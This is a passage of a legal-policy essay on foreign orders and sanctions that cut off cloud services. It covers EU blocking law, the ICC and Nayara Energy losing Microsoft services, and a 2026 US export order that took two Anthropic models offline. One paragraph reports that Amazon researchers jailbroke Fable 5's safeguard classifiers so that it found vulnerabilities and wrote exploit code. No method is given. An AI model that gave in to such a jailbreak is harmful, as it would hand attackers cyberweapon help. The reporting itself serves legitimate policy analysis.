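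Other parts of the GDPR might offer a little protection against foreign orders. A cloud provider that handles personal data for a customer may generally process it only on the customer's instructions, unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. An American order doesn't meet either condition, and the GDPR counts erasing data as processing. A provider that deleted a Rotterdam hospital's patient records on American orders would therefore probably break EU law. Shutting down the servers but leaving the records intact would less clearly break it, although the GDPR also requires providers to protect the availability of their systems.

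The EU Blocking Regulation could forbid a shutdown, as the Telekom case suggests, but only if the American order was based on a law listed in the regulation's annex. The annex as amended in 2018 lists American statutes and regulations on Cuba and Iran. It omits the Export Control Reform Act, the general export regulations that the Commerce Department administers, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The Iran regulations in the annex were made under that last act, so the EU has blocked only one use of the emergency power.

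A provider could violate the regulation by cutting off a German customer under the Iran sanctions, but would not violate it by halting the same customer's servers under an export control order about advanced AI.

Even a longer annex would leave a gap, because the regulation applies mainly to companies incorporated in the EU and to people who live or work there. It would bind the German GmbH and its technicians in Frankfurt. The American parent is not incorporated in the EU, and its engineers could send the stop command from Seattle. The GmbH might break the law if it deliberately let them, but it may be unable to prevent them.

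China's Decree 835 comes closest to a general law against shutdowns ordered from abroad. It can cover export controls as well as sanctions, and the government can use it without first amending a list of foreign laws. Chinese companies operate the AWS and Microsoft cloud regions in mainland China, so a prohibition order would apply to the companies that run the servers. However, the decree can prevent a shutdown only if officials identify the American measure in time.

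### What a host state would have to enact

A host state that wanted to forbid foreign shutdowns could prohibit providers from suspending, degrading or deleting a service in the country because of a foreign government's order, unless a domestic authority agreed. The ban would have to cover indirect methods, such as withholding encryption keys or revoking the credentials that servers need to run. It would also need to apply whichever foreign statute the order relied on, because if it covered only particular statutes, the home state could use a different one.

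The ban would also have to apply to the parent, which the territorial principle would allow. Germany could collect fines only from assets within its reach, but hyperscalers own expensive data centers in Europe and earn a great deal there. A fine based on worldwide turnover, as in the GDPR, would matter more to them than one of €500,000. But violating American export controls can bring a criminal fine of $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, so executives in Seattle might still obey the American government.

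A narrow law would probably fare better in an American court than France's does. Under *Aérospatiale*, judges should look for a specific foreign interest, and keeping a hospital's systems running is easier to recognize as one than a general wish to control evidence. But that case was about documents for a civil trial, and American judges tend to defer to the government on national security. They might not suspend a stop order while they considered the German law.

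The EU's quickest existing way to forbid compliance with an American law is to add the law to the annex of its blocking statute. The Commission can do this itself, and supporters of the International Criminal Court have urged it to do so over American sanctions on the court. The Commission adopted the Iran amendments on 6 June 2018, four weeks after the United States announced that it would reimpose sanctions. The European Parliament and the member states then had two months to object, so the amendments took effect only on 7 August. This was soon enough because the first American sanctions returned that same day, and those on Bank Melli returned in November.

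National governments can move faster. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 lets a minister forbid compliance with foreign measures that threaten British trade. The trade secretary invoked it on 30 June 1982, about a week after Reagan extended the pipeline embargo, and instructed specific companies not to comply on 2 August. A country without such a law would have to pass one, but a parliament can do that within days in a crisis. Germany's parliament approved a bank rescue law within a week in October 2008. China's decree took effect on publication.

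All of these routes would probably be too slow to prevent a shutdown. A ban passed afterwards could only require the provider to restore the service, as the Hamburg court did when it ordered Telekom to honor its contracts. Telekom controlled its own network and could reconnect the bank, but a German cloud subsidiary might depend on an American parent that was still under orders not to help.

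## Customers cut off under sanctions: the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

No American authority had ordered Deutsche Telekom to disconnect Bank Melli, and sanctions usually work without such an order. A government lists a person or organization and forbids companies to serve anyone on the list. Each company must then work out what it supplies to those listed and stop supplying it. The sanctions need not mention cloud services or name a provider, but for a customer who depends on a cloud provider, they have the same effect as an order to cut off service.

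In 2025, Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, lost his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. The Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy lost its Microsoft services the same year after the EU sanctioned it, and got them back after suing in Delhi.

### How a listing binds a provider

The American sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets him block foreigners' property and prohibit dealings with them. President Trump used it against the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 6 February 2025. The court, which tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and other grave crimes, had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister over the war in Gaza,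 although neither Israel nor the United States is a member.

The text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025). Its annex named only Khan, but the secretary of state could add others. Several provisions matter to a cloud provider:

- **Services.** Nobody bound by the order may provide "funds, goods, or services" to a listed person or for that person's benefit.
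- **Contracts.** The ban applies even if the company signed a contract before the order.
- **Subsidiaries.** The order binds every "United States person", which includes an American company's foreign branches, subsidiaries and employees.
- **Notice.** The government does not have to warn people before listing them.
- **Helpers.** The secretary of state can also list foreigners who give a listed person "technological support".

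Under this definition, American law binds a US provider's German subsidiary directly, as well as the parent. The Dutch court in the Sensor case rejected a similar claim.

The penalties also apply wherever the servers are. The act sets a maximum civil penalty per violation of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more, and the Treasury raises the $250,000 figure with inflation. The government doesn't have to show that the company meant to break the law to impose a civil penalty. A deliberate violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

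The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the sanctions list, and companies check their customers against it. No judge has to approve a listing in advance. OFAC can soften the effect with general licenses, which allow everyone to continue certain dealings. For example, *General License No. 10* (2025) allowed 30 days to wind down dealings with those listed on 4 September 2025, as long as any payments to them went into blocked accounts.

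A president can also use the act against a whole country. In June 2024 the Treasury, with a few exceptions, barred Americans from providing anyone in Russia with cloud services for business management and industrial design software. It gave companies three months to comply.

### Khan's email account

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that banks had frozen his accounts. Justice Info reported that he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

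Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the ICC since February about disconnecting the official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, said the same in June, according to heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. This is consistent with the report that Khan lost his account, because the ICC was the customer and Khan was one of its users, so Microsoft could go on serving the ICC without him. Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade* reports that Microsoft also confirmed to a Dutch website, iBestuur, that a sanctioned official no longer had access to its services.

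The dispute is about who decided to cut off Khan. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British members of parliament in February 2026 that the ICC did, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). One member objected that Khan was cut off because Microsoft had to follow the sanctions. "We did," Milward answered, but he added that the ICC switches its own users on and off, just as Parliament's digital service decides which members have email.

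*At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (Krytyka Polityczna, 2026) cites Dutch newspaper reports from early 2026 that Microsoft had explicitly suggested to the ICC what it should do, and that the whole organization's email could otherwise have been at risk. This second-hand account fits the wording of the American order, since Microsoft was arguably providing a service for Khan's benefit as long as he kept his mailbox. OFAC's general guidance lets Americans deal with an organization that a listed person leads, provided they don't deal with that person. Removing Khan's account would therefore have made the rest of the contract much safer for Microsoft.

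If the Dutch reports are right, an ICC administrator may well have closed the account, as Microsoft implies, but the ICC had little choice because keeping that mailbox open would have put all its others at risk.

Lobbying may also have limited the damage. In an email to a Dutch senator on 26 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that the sanctions had originally been much broader and that the Dutch government had helped narrow them. Microsoft had also made its own case in Washington. It said the narrower sanctions allowed it to keep serving the ICC.

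### The United States lists the whole ICC

The United States put four ICC judges on its sanctions list on 5 June 2025, and OFAC announced the first general licenses under the order the same day (*Counter Narcotics Designations; International Criminal Court-related Designations*, 2025). By July 2026 the list included Khan and a dozen other ICC staff, according to Quell's *UK watchdog upholds ICC prosecutor Khan's suspension* (2026). In August the United States added the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane (OFAC, *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation*, 2026).

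The ICC had already decided to replace its Microsoft office software with Open Desk, an open-source package developed for the German government, according to the University of Reading's *'ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech'* (2025). In September 2026, it decided to give up all IT systems owned by companies under US jurisdiction, according to *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) in the Russian trade publication CNews.

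On 9 October 2026 the United States put the ICC itself on its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate". But the Treasury issued four general licenses at the same time, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One allows the dealings needed to keep the ICC running for 180 days, and another covers IT services.

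Reports differ on what the sanctions mean for software companies. Quell (2026) writes in *‘Piece by piece’* that the sanctions cut the ICC off from American technology companies and give American businesses six months to wind down their dealings with it. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing a Dutch newspaper, reports in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) that the IT license has no end date and lets American companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining the ICC's business software. Both reports can be right if the six months apply to most dealings and software has its own exemption.

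The United States could therefore have in effect ordered American companies to stop supplying all software to the ICC, but it seems to have held back. The State Department told the Dutch newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions when these suit American economic and security interests. OFAC can revoke a general license at any time, so the exemption gives the ICC little reason to stay with Microsoft.

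It is unclear whether Microsoft still serves the ICC. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) said in September that Microsoft had stopped, but the claim comes from one defense lawyer quoted by the Russian news agency TASS. Three ICC judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions against them and the order authorizing those sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

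### What the Netherlands did

The Netherlands, which hosts the ICC, relied mainly on diplomacy. When the Dutch government was asked in 2025 what it would do to restore the ICC's access to services such as email, it said it recognized American jurisdiction over American companies. It left those companies to decide how to deal with American sanctions and raised its concerns with U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It also asked other ICC members to talk to companies based in their countries.

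Members of the Tweede Kamer asked whether any organization that used American digital services, including the ministries and the chamber itself, could lose them at any moment without a judge's involvement. The government answered that the sanctions were a specific measure for a specific situation, but acknowledged the risks of depending on a few technology companies. That was true of the sanctions on Khan, but it did not really answer the question, because the emergency powers act doesn't require a judge's approval for future listings either.

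In March 2025, Akane urged the EU to use its Blocking Regulation to protect the ICC. When the United States later sanctioned the whole court, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, still called using the regulation the "nuclear option", though he had discussed with the European Commission how to use it quickly. Eight countries, including the Netherlands, Britain, France and Japan, jointly objected to the sanctions.

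### Nayara loses its Microsoft services

Nayara's refinery at Vadinar can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The company accounts for about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns a large share of Nayara. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 in a new round of measures over Russia's war in Ukraine.

Microsoft is based in the United States and Nayara in India, but the sanctions came from the EU. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, and other companies for any business they do wholly or partly there. An Indian company serving an Indian customer entirely within India would have no duty to follow them. But Microsoft has subsidiaries, staff and data centers in Europe, so it had to consider whether they played any part in Nayara's service. It also had to interpret the ban on making "economic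 resources" available to a listed company, a term that doesn't obviously cover an email subscription.

When Microsoft suspended the services, Nayara's employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to the Indian internet firm Rediff for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara complained that Microsoft was also denying it access to its own data, even though Nayara had fully paid for its licenses. It argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions, as WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reports.

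Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court and asked for an interim injunction to restore the services. On 28 July Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice, which called on Microsoft to respond but did not order it to restore the services. Microsoft restored them before the next hearing, and Nayara withdrew the case on 30 July, 12 days after the EU listed the company.

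The outage itself may have been shorter. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* says Microsoft cut off the services on a Monday, apparently 28 July, which would mean the outage lasted about two days. If the listing prompted the cutoff, the outage lasted no more than 12 days.

The judge never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend Nayara's services. He said there was no reason to keep the case pending once Microsoft had restored them, and allowed Nayara to return to court if the same thing happened again, according to *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025). Nayara still said the court had decided in its favor, and WorldECR ran the headline *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025).

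Microsoft may have restored Nayara's service because it expected to lose the court case in Delhi, or because it feared for its business in India. It may also have had reassurance from the EU. IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) quotes the company saying it was discussing continued service for Nayara with the EU.

The refinery kept running, but at a reduced rate. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the reduction to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The loss of email and office software therefore apparently did less harm than the sanctions' effect on shipping.

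### How the two cases compare

In both cases a government chose the target and left others to decide which services to cut off. Microsoft and the ICC discussed Khan's account for some time, and only he lost access. Microsoft seems to have decided about Nayara by itself, and the whole company lost its email. The outcomes differed partly because the United States had listed one official of an organization that Microsoft could still serve, whereas the EU had listed Nayara itself. When the United States later listed the whole ICC, a special license prevented a similar cutoff.

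Microsoft also acted faster against Nayara, which lost its services within ten days of the EU's listing, than against Khan, who lost his account sometime in the roughly three months between the American order and AP's report.

India had a practical advantage over the Netherlands because Nayara took Microsoft's Indian subsidiary to the Delhi High Court. But the court might have had much less influence if the sanctions had been American. Microsoft would then have had to choose between disobeying an Indian judge and exposing its executives in Redmond to prosecution. Microsoft has since promised to fight some orders against European customers in court, but it would still have to comply if it lost. Nayara's success is therefore better evidence of what a host state's courts can do about sanctions from a third country than about sanctions from the provider's home state.

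### Why companies cut more than the law requires

Companies often go further than sanctions require, which lawyers call over-compliance. In May 2025 a Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer that some organizations were already restricting services in anticipation of US sanctions. The government was trying to talk them out of it, and mentioned banks in particular. A ministry note of 3 June, CIO Rijk's *Kamervragen betreffende de rol van Microsoft bij Amerikaanse sancties* (2025), confirms that officials were discussing this with Dutch businesses. AP also found that some nongovernmental organizations had stopped working with the ICC, and that the leaders of one would not answer emails from court officials.

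This caution makes financial sense. Suppose a provider earns $20,000 a year from a customer and cannot tell whether sanctions cover the service. If it keeps serving the customer and sanctions do apply, it could face a long investigation and a penalty of more than $250,000 per violation. If it cuts the customer off unnecessarily, it loses $20,000 a year and may have to defend a lawsuit. Most lawyers would tell it to cut the customer off, even if they thought the service was probably legal.

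Slow or unclear guidance makes this worse. OFAC issued its first general licenses under the ICC order four months after Trump listed Khan. The emergency powers act also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, but it is debatable whether that covers a mailbox an employer pays for. A company can ask OFAC for its own license, but it usually has to stop the service while it waits.

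Fear of sanctions also affects companies that the American ban doesn't bind. In September 2026, before the United States had put the ICC on its sanctions list, the Dutch company ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). ProcoliX provides cloud services and secure email, which the ICC needs from European companies if it is to leave American providers. But the United States can list a foreign company for helping a listed person, and that company could then lose its bank accounts and American software. The ICC can therefore still lose service because of American sanctions after moving its data to a Dutch provider.

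A government can reduce over-compliance by stating clearly what companies may continue to do, as OFAC did for IT services in October 2026. In an emergency it would have less time to do this, and a provider that received a vague order about one customer or one AI system might switch off more than the government wanted and wait for permission before turning anything back on.

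## The 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world. A few hours earlier, the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them without a license. The department used export control law, but the effect resembled the over-compliance that sanctions often cause, because Anthropic also cut off Americans to be sure of excluding foreign nationals. The general public had no access for 19 days.

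### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone and added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that might help with a cyberattack.

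Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

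The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, also said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had received no warning of a national security threat before it was given 90 minutes to pull the model.

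Anthropic probably knew that officials were unhappy, even if it did not expect an export order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

They also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it could make a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code. These were Anthropic's own tests, and its first public statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit. Still, the government has published no evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

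Some observers suspected a political motive for the export order. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

### The letter of 12 June

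The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required a license before the company could export, re-export or transfer either model, and it treated access by a foreign national anywhere in the world as an export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

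Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying, although the order did not bar it from serving Americans. It later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a Canadian in Boston as well as one in Toronto. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. For business customers, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every employee who typed a prompt.

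The shutdown therefore affected organizations that the government did not want to exclude. These included the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

Reddie suggests that cutting off everyone may also have served a political purpose. It gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington. But Anthropic's practical explanation is convincing, at least for the first days. A partial shutdown could have exposed the company's executives to prosecution if any foreigners had kept their access. When Commerce later allowed some American organizations to use Mythos again, it had to exempt their foreign employees explicitly.

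### How the models left the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds

Customers could use Fable 5 through Anthropic's website and apps, or through the three largest American clouds. Each cloud had a different arrangement with Anthropic, which affected who had to act.

AWS (2026) offered access in two ways. The first was Amazon Bedrock, which runs AI models on AWS's own infrastructure. Yun (2026), writing on AWS's news blog, listed two Bedrock regions at launch, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. The second was the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for, and which was available in North America, South America, Europe and Asia Pacific. Anthropic could presumably close its own platform, but it needed AWS to cut off access through Bedrock.

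AWS posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, four hours and five minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). If the reported 90-minute deadline is right, AWS posted the notice more than two and a half hours after the deadline, though it may have cut off access earlier.

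The request came from Anthropic, and there is no sign that Commerce sent AWS a separate order. But AWS had its own reason to agree, because the export regulations also penalize anyone who knowingly helps another company violate them.

Anthropic itself runs the models offered on Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI applications, using Microsoft's machines (Microsoft, 2026). Customers choose between a global data zone and an American one. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, suspended Fable 5 that day in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot, citing Anthropic's announcement (GitHub, 2026).

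Less is public about Google. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June but do not mention the suspension. Anthropic promised on 30 June to "re-enable" access on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry, which implies that all three had lost it. It is unclear exactly when Google and Foundry customers lost the models.

Other software companies had built Fable 5 into their products and had to react overnight. GitLab users who selected the model got error messages until engineers removed it from the service, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Users could switch to another model by hand. The cloud company Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether access would ever return.

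The episode is striking mainly for its speed. A letter from an American official took a service offline in a Swedish data center before most Swedes woke up the next morning, whereas in 1982 France had two months to requisition Dresser's compressors.

This shutdown was unusually easy to carry out. Anthropic knew where it sold its own product and wanted to comply. The cloud providers only had to refuse requests for two models, and AWS told customers that its other models were unaffected. Nobody ordered a provider to halt machines running customers' own programs, which would have required it to find the right workloads and stop them, possibly against the customers' wishes. The case also doesn't show how an order would work against a model whose developer refuses to cooperate, or against a stolen copy running under someone else's account.

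### Two weeks of negotiation

Anthropic and the government talked daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown that he had found the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter removed the license requirement for about 100 American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

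On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown.

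Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
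- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued earlier work. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, and an executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary system in which developers would give officials early access to some models. That system looked less voluntary after the shutdown. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) describes early access as part of what Anthropic gave in exchange for getting its model back.

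The order also seems to have influenced OpenAI, which received no such order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organizations at the administration's request. The company called the limited release a short-term step and said that government approval should not become the long-term default.

### How the models came back

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July and promised to restore it on the three clouds as quickly as possible. Some Bedrock customers had access that same day. Early that morning, American time, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod got an answer from the model through AWS's American regions. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model listed as active in Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo, but not in Stockholm, one of the two original regions. An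 option that routes requests to regions around the world returned errors.

Customers of Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry regained access soon after 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an AI newsletter's review of the episode. Info-Tech still described AWS's restoration as pending that week, so providers probably restored access at different times. Google Cloud's *Claude Fable 5* page later listed the model as generally available.

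Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer than American ones. Anthropic did not restore all access at once when the license requirement ended. By then it had restored the model only to approved US organizations, and it was still discussing access for its international partners with the government.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law on exports of American goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a rule that lists an item and the destinations for which exporters need a license.

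An is-informed letter is much faster. BIS privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a license, and the requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that those letters dealt with specific customers and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

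Formally, the letter did not ban anything, because Anthropic could apply for a license. Until Commerce granted one, though, the effect was the same.

The order could reach people inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California has exported them to China. The rule does not apply to citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

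Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code**, part of the 2018 act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

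Neither provision mentions remote use of an AI model. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

### Is using a model an export?

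Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes the best case for the government. Three days after the shutdown, before the letter became public, he concluded in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the legal authority was plausible. He distinguished three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

Commerce might be trying to control the model's weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself. That would restrict Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but not ordinary users, who never receive them. Commerce might instead be trying to control the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. Finally, Commerce might be trying to control all access to the running model.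 Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that such access counts as an export. He wrote that Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

The published letter made that defense harder. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the letter applied to the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items they might help someone build.

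The essay's main objection is that a user does not receive the technology. Someone in Paris sends a question to Fable 5 and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. When BIS revised its definition of a release in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

In advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS considered remote use of software to be a service, not an export, provided the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency can change its position, but courts usually expect it to explain why, and the letter apparently gave no explanation.

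Commerce would probably answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which they ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. That is also possible but laborious, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

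That comparison does not fully answer the security concern, since distillation may be easier and more valuable than reconstructing source code. But it suggests that the existing rules don't treat everything a determined user could extract as already released. Distillation is a reason to limit suspicious accounts that ask millions of questions, but it does little to justify requiring a French lawyer to get a license to summarize a contract.

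The letter relied on section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but it covered people from every foreign country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' cyber abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using that section to impose a worldwide license requirement. Commerce could argue that a Chinese agent might use a British person's account, though on that reasoning the list of countries would hardly matter.

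The government's argument is stronger for servers abroad. AWS offered Fable in its Stockholm region, although much of the commentary assumes that the model's weights never left the United States. If AWS ran the model on servers there, someone had sent a copy of the weights to Sweden, and sending a controlled file abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. Commerce could probably have restricted further copies without claiming power over remote access. That would have limited where providers could run the model, but a customer in Stockholm could still have used it on a server in Virginia.

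The critics have the better reading of how the existing rules apply to ordinary users. The government's authority over the weights, and over foreign employees who handle them, is much less doubtful. Commerce might also have considered sanctions under the emergency powers act, but that act has its own exception for informational materials.

### Anthropic complied and a customer sued

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. It chose to negotiate and does not appear to have challenged the order in court, although it was already suing the Pentagon over the supply-chain designation.

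Microsoft was able to withhold the Dublin emails without penalty while judges considered the warrant, but an is-informed letter takes effect without a judge's approval. If Anthropic had kept the models running while it sued, each day could have added to the violations Commerce might punish.

A lawsuit would also have been difficult. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the law that courts normally use to review federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic also had a business reason to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

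Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and that the model and its answers were informational materials of the kind the emergency powers act protects. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the court ruled on whether they were legal.

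Both sides avoided the risk of losing in court, but the legal question remains open. Commerce could send a similar letter to another AI company and expect it to comply first, because a company that loses money every day its product is offline has a strong reason to settle before a court rules.

Some members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for an explanation. In a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), they wrote that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers and raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

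### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would settle part of the dispute. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

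Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act were mainly worried that a Chinese company that cannot legally buy the most advanced American chips can rent time on them through a cloud provider. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that the bill could also change how BIS interprets its authority over remote access to AI models. The Senate version includes language meant to spare low-risk software services.

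The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, offered its text again on 17 June as an amendment to a larger bill. *Remote Access Security Act* (Lawler, 2026) defines remote access to include a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the commerce secretary makes a finding about that use. The user could be in any country, so a Canadian in Boston who used a model in Virginia could fall under the definition, as could a user in Toronto.

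Mayer Brown and other critics treat the bill as evidence against the June order, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that Commerce already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, and the earlier BIS opinions are better evidence. Legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about existing powers, and one chamber's vote does not determine what a 2018 act means.

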